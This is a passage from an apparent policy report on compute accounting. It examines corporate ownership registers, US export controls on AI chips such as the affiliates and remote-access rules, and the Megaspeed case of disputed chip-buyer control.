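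Tax authorities and anti-money-laundering supervisors have their own access to the registers. An AI regulator doesn't obviously belong to either group, so it might need a change in the law or help from an agency that has access. The 2024 directive also gives the bodies that run the registers more responsibility for checking what companies file. For compute accounting, this checking may matter more than public access, since a regulator that can see an entry still has to decide whether to believe it.

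The UK has kept its register public, but until recently Companies House, which runs it, published most of what companies filed without verifying it. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and the people who control new companies have had to prove their identity, and existing ones had a transition period that was due to end a year later. This should make it harder to list an invented person. However, the check only confirms that the named owner exists and is who they claim to be, not that they own the company or that nobody else does.

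Much of the British data also points to companies instead of people. A 2024 copy of Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists DeepMind Holdings Limited, which has at least 75% of the votes, as the only current controller. It lists Alphabet as a former controller, although DeepMind was still part of the group. The register generally records the nearest qualifying company in the ownership chain, so a regulator would have to follow the chain up from the holding company to reach Alphabet.

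No reliable error rate appears to exist for any of these registers. To calculate one, researchers would need to know the true owners from another source, which is rarely available for private companies. For a small number of large compute buyers, a regulator could ask for shareholder lists and consolidated accounts and compare them with what each company had filed.

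## What happens when ownership ties are hidden

A company may correct a careless error in its parent record when asked, but one that wants to hide its owner will not. No compute rule has been in force long enough to show how common such concealment would be. The best evidence comes from US export controls on AI chips, under which a sale can depend on who the buyer's parent company is.

Export cases are a harsh test of ownership records because buyers of restricted chips have a stronger reason to hide their ownership than most AI developers would. A chip buyer that discloses a Chinese parent probably doesn't get the chips, whereas a developer that discloses an affiliate gets a larger compute total and perhaps some extra duties.

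### The ultimate parent's headquarters

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), such as China. The rule applies wherever the buyer is located, so the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs the same scrutiny as a buyer in Shanghai.

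In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the broader AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. Data centres that were otherwise following the rules could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

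Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites a *South China Morning Post* report that some Chinese AI firms had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. An estimate of hundreds of thousands of servers comes from one unnamed source, so it is weak evidence of the scale. The article describes these purchases as legal, but BIS says they needed a licence all along.

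If these firms believed their purchases were legal, they had little reason to hide their parent companies, and LEI records could have worked well. An exporter would look up the buyer's ultimate parent and its headquarters address. It would have to ignore the parent's legal address, because a Chinese group's top company may be incorporated elsewhere, as Alibaba's is in the Cayman Islands.

The guidance doesn't define "ultimate parent", so an exporter and BIS could still disagree about whether a company that controls the buyer without consolidating it counts as one. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners too, but LEI records don't name them.

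### The 50% rule

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with US technology. For years, a listed company's subsidiaries could still buy this technology if they were legally separate and not listed themselves. In September 2025 BIS tried to end this with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically covers any company in which listed companies own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

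BIS's 50% rule adds together the stakes that listed companies hold in a buyer. In an example from the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, one listed company owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 20%, so the rule covers the buyer. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of Company A, and A owns half of Company B, the rule covers B even though the listed company's indirect stake is only 25%. But control alone doesn't trigger the rule, so a listed company could own 49% of a buyer and choose its board without bringing it under the rule. The rule also doesn't cover US companies, whoever owns them.

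LEI parent records are poorly suited to this test because they would probably omit both the 30% and the 20% owner. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters can't comply without information on a foreign buyer's owners at every level, up to the individuals at the top of the ownership chain.

The rule's most useful feature for compute accounting is how it handles uncertainty. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer but not how much, it must determine the share, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. A compute rule could likewise require a provider to hold a large order until the buyer has explained a "non-public" parent.

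The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, so there is little evidence on how well it works. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own limits on rare earth exports. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS extended the suspension just before it ran out. The rule will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

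### Ownership checks on cloud customers

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them in a third country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent but didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. BIS now says the rule always prohibited such rentals.

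A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses rentals directly. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to a company that is from a listed country or has its ultimate parent there.

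A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an Nvidia H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. At 50% utilisation, those chips would need more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

This is probably the closest existing rule to compute accounting by corporate family, because it combines a parent test with a measure of computing power. It also adds up the capacity of "linked data centres" that share computing resources or workloads. But it doesn't add up all the compute that a customer's affiliates rent, so it wouldn't give a regulator the family's total.

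BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that companies already providing access above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

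The same rule gives some buyers a reason to prove who their parent company is. It introduces chip licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports an exemption for companies with a US ultimate parent if they meet reporting requirements. A verified parent record would help an honest subsidiary of a US company, but would also make a false claim to a US parent more valuable.

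The rule may face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought the law needed changing.

### Megaspeed's owners

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-documented case of a large chip buyer whose control is in dispute. Its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 115,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in around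 20 days.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against the company in their joint statement of November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed says it follows US export rules.

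On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited a significant risk of diversion, which is weaker than a finding that diversion took place.

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, a subsidiary of a Chinese gaming group. The ownership history below comes from the Straits Times article and the same newspaper's *Alice Huang's other business*. The last column shows what an accurate LEI record should have contained in each period, assuming the owner consolidated Megaspeed in its accounts.

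| Period | Registered owner | Parent in an accurate LEI record |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2023 | 7Road Holdings, a Hong Kong-listed Chinese gaming group | 7Road Holdings |
| March–November 2023 | Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company | Huang Le Limited |
| Since November 2023 | Swiftdata, a Singapore company that one Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, wholly owns | Swiftdata |

7Road sold Megaspeed eight months before the ultimate-parent rule took effect. The public records since then list no Chinese parent company. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China.

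The dispute is about Alice Huang's role at Megaspeed. She ran the company in 2023 and left its board that November, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says she remained its chief executive, chairperson and one of its "key controllers". RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) calls her the controlling shareholder, which conflicts with the company register. The register and the ministry could both be right, since someone can control a company without owning its shares.

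An LEI parent record would not have revealed this tie even if every entry were true. The record could name Swiftdata as the parent, and Swiftdata could give "natural persons" as its reason for naming no parent of its own, because Tan owns it. An exporter that checked the ultimate parent's headquarters would have found a company in Singapore. The beneficial-owner test in the US cloud proposal might have identified Huang, because it covers anyone with substantial control, but only if Megaspeed had named her or a provider had discovered her role.

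Swiftdata might not have operated from its headquarters address, either. When the Straits Times visited the company's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm whose co-founder said he had been there for more than four years and didn't know Swiftdata. An LEI issuer that checked the address against the Singapore register would still have found a match.

Yet parent records could have let a program add up the compute of Megaspeed's subsidiaries, which is mainly what compute accounting needs, even if the records didn't show who controlled Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* found seven subsidiaries in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts, in five overseas markets and each at least 99% owned by Megaspeed. All seven would have needed LEIs and to have named Megaspeed as their parent.

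That would fail if the same person controlled another compute buyer outside the group. Huang also owned VFO International Group, a Hong Kong company that trade records list as a supplier of equipment to Megaspeed's subsidiaries. In April 2025 she transferred her shares to a British Virgin Islands company whose beneficial owner is unknown. Leaving VFO out would not change a compute total because it sold hardware, but LEI records would also miss a compute buyer tied to the group in the same way.

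### Alibaba's financing and the Inspur allegation

Megaspeed is connected to Alibaba through Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the companies placed on the Entity List alongside it. The Singapore register lists Alibaba Group Holding as Apex's ultimate holding company, and an accurate LEI record should too.

The tie between Apex and Megaspeed is financial. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the security was for a loan. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have used Apex to finance billions of dollars of chip purchases. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

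A lender with security over a company's assets isn't normally its parent, so an LEI record would not show this tie, and probably shouldn't. According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba was also one of Megaspeed's major cloud customers. That relationship would matter more for compute accounting, because Megaspeed's usage records could show how much compute Alibaba's companies had rented, and those companies' LEI records could then help group the purchases.

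The evidence about Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US restrictions, is much thinner. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to look into Megaspeed's ownership and affiliations. Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) says he warned that the company might have used shell companies and subsidiaries to move technology to China, and that Megaspeed reportedly received chips by a complex route involving Inspur.

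This allegation concerns who supplied the chips, not whether Inspur owned Megaspeed, so Megaspeed's parent record could neither confirm nor refute it. Parent records for Inspur's overseas subsidiaries might help an investigator recognise one of them on an invoice, but the investigator would first need to obtain the invoice.

### Tracking companies or chips

Sceptics can argue from such cases that identifiers burden the wrong companies, because honest groups would fill in their parent records while a group with something to hide would put a company with no visible parent between itself and the seller. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes an analysis by Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, that raises this problem for cloud customer checks. Fist points out that a customer who can pay for a frontier training run can also afford shell companies and fake identification.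 He still thought customer checks were a solid way to close some of the gaps.

The sceptics would instead track the hardware. A shell company can be set up cheaply in days, whereas 10,000 chips need a building, a large power supply and a seller. A regulator could get serial numbers from chip makers and visit data centres to check that the chips are still there.

The Megaspeed investigation offers some support for this. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected a Megaspeed site with Singapore's authorities the next month. Newsmax relays a report that US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian facility tied to the company. Megaspeed has since hired a law firm to conduct a "census" of its chips. None of these steps depended on knowing who controlled the company.

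US prosecutors have also charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the joint statement. Charges aren't convictions, but these suggest that investigators can sometimes trace chips when the paperwork is false. They don't show how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

Tracking chips has a serious weakness for compute accounting, however, because inspectors can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. If three subsidiaries each rented 10,000 chips in different data centres, inspectors could find all 30,000 where they should be and still not know that one group was using them. BIS's new rule on remote access exists because a company can use chips without possessing them. A regulator could track chips to find private clusters that appear on no cloud bill, but would still need a list of companies to work out which developer each cluster served.

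### Signed statements and large purchases

Supporters of identifiers can reply that a declaration can be useful even if the company lies. If a law requires a buyer to name its parent and affiliates, an officer has to sign the answer. An investigator who finds a contract or payment that contradicts that answer can then pursue the false statement without proving that the company planned to evade a compute threshold.

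The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already drafted a certificate that could serve as a starting point. Under one licence exception in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an exporter had to obtain a signed statement from the company that would own the chips. The company agreed not to transfer them without permission to any company located, or with an ultimate parent, outside a list of approved countries. It also agreed to restrictions on renting out the chips to such companies for training the most advanced AI models. The exporter had to send the statement to BIS once a buyer's chips reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

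The certificate shows that a regulator can write such a requirement, but not that the requirement works. BIS stopped enforcing the rule's new requirements in May 2025 and formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Most of the evidence that penalties work still comes from banking.

A signed statement can also be truthful but leave out who controls a company if the form doesn't ask the right questions. If a form had asked Megaspeed for its parent company, it could truthfully have answered "Swiftdata". A better form would ask who can direct the company, who pays for its compute, and which other compute buyers those people or companies control. Singapore already requires most companies to give the authorities a confidential list of their controllers. In a case like Megaspeed's, officials could compare that list with evidence about who was running the company.

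The reply also depends on frontier-scale buyers being few enough to investigate. The Megaspeed case partly supports this. The company's publicly available accounts show that its total assets rose from US$32.9 million in 2023 to almost US$3 billion in 2024, and US officials noticed it in 2024. But we can't tell from known cases how many large buyers have gone unnoticed.

The investigation was also slow. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't restrict Megaspeed until 17 months later. A developer could finish a model long before a similar investigation established who owned its suppliers or affiliates. To be useful, the ownership check would have to happen before a large contract began. A buyer that couldn't document who controlled it would then have to wait for its compute, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove what the buyer was hiding.
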